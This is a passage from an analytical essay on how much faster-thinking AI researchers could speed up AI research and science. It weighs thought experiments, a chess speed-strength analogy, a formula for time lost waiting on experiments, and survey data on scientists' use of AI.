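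The new model also moved the expected date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because it used a different method to estimate the speed-up from partial automation. New data had a smaller effect.

Greenblatt and Lifland make the best general argument for a large effect from speed. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp has 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has a week, 800 employees and nobody better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has fifty years and 200,000 employees, all world-class. If NormalCorp would make SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its time or less, they argue, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20. (The fiftyfold speed includes a factor of three because AI can work round the clock.)

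One objection is that AI research may depend on labour and computing power as wheat farming depends on water and land. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would produce far less wheat, but a farm with a hundred times as much would produce hardly any more. One reply is that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, so today's balance between labour and computing power is unlikely to be special. Another reply is a thought experiment about aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and wonder whether reaching human speed would help them. They would have no better reason than we do to think that returns diminish just above their own level.

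Chess is a counterexample to this symmetry. In Laskos's tests, cutting Houdini from 128,000 nodes a move to 2,000 lowered its rating by more than 1,300 Elo, while a 64-fold increase from 128,000 raised it by less than 700. Once a program is past the steepest part of its curve of strength against speed, it loses more from any slowdown than it gains from an equal speed-up, and below that part the opposite is true. Draws explain some of Houdini's asymmetry, and research might follow a different curve, but the thought experiment can't rule out a similar bend.

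### Waiting for experiments

Thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. If waiting for experiments takes up a share w of a project and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1/(w + (1 − w)/s).

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only twice as fast. If waiting takes 10 percent of the time, the project goes 9.9 times as fast, and at 1 percent it goes 91 times as fast. The outside world would seem almost motionless to a mind running at a thousand times human speed. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that such a mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

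AI research is better placed than most fields to benefit from faster researchers because its experiments run on computers, but those experiments still take time. Measuring a change to Stockfish to within one Elo point takes two months on a single processor core. To a programmer sped up a thousandfold, that would feel like more than 160 years. Because test games can run side by side, the programmer could bring the wait back to what feels like two months, but only by using a thousand times as many cores.

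Other experiments can't be divided up so easily. Trammell points out that a training run consists partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More computers allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each run. The thinking has a similar limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements need several rounds of building and testing. Trammell adds that standard growth models leave out this limit, and that it could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The limit on dividing up the thinking applies mainly to large numbers of AI researchers. A single very fast mind would largely avoid it, but would still have to wait for long experiments, as the researchers would.

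There is now some evidence on how these delays affect ordinary science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. Forty-one percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

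The survey is only a rough guide to fast human-level AI. The scientists joined through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and they were using AI as an assistant. Codreanu and colleagues also did not assess whether the untested hypotheses were any good, so a long backlog could mean that laboratories are holding up discoveries, or that AI makes it easy to produce plausible ideas that would mostly fail.

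Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how far the same limits could hold back a much more capable AI. According to a Korean summary of its economic scenarios, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), AI with current abilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output could rise 15 to 16 times. Anthropic presents these as scenarios, not forecasts. By the formula above, a sixteenfold gain would mean that about 6 percent of the work still went at its old speed, even in two fields that do little laboratory work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) also warn that gains in some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

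Better judgement can shorten the wait by reducing the number of experiments. In the project where waiting takes half the time, thinking a thousand times as fast only about doubles the pace. If a better researcher also needs only half as many experiments, the project goes about four times as fast. Thinking even faster would barely help, but halving the number of experiments again would nearly double the pace.

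A fast mind of ordinary ability could get part of this benefit by thinking harder about each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI researchers to check designs for errors, watch experiments as they run and stop them once the result is clear. This is partly why they allow a factor of 3 for extra researchers even when computing power is scarce. How much the extra thinking helps depends on whether a researcher's bad choices come from haste or from blind spots that more thinking doesn't remove.

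Choosing well among ideas also becomes more important as they become easier to generate. Interviewed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu hoped that AI could help laboratories rank their hypotheses by novelty, feasibility and expected value. It is hard to compare an easy experiment that would add little with an expensive one that might matter a great deal. About half of the scientists in the survey said AI was steering their own work towards safer projects.
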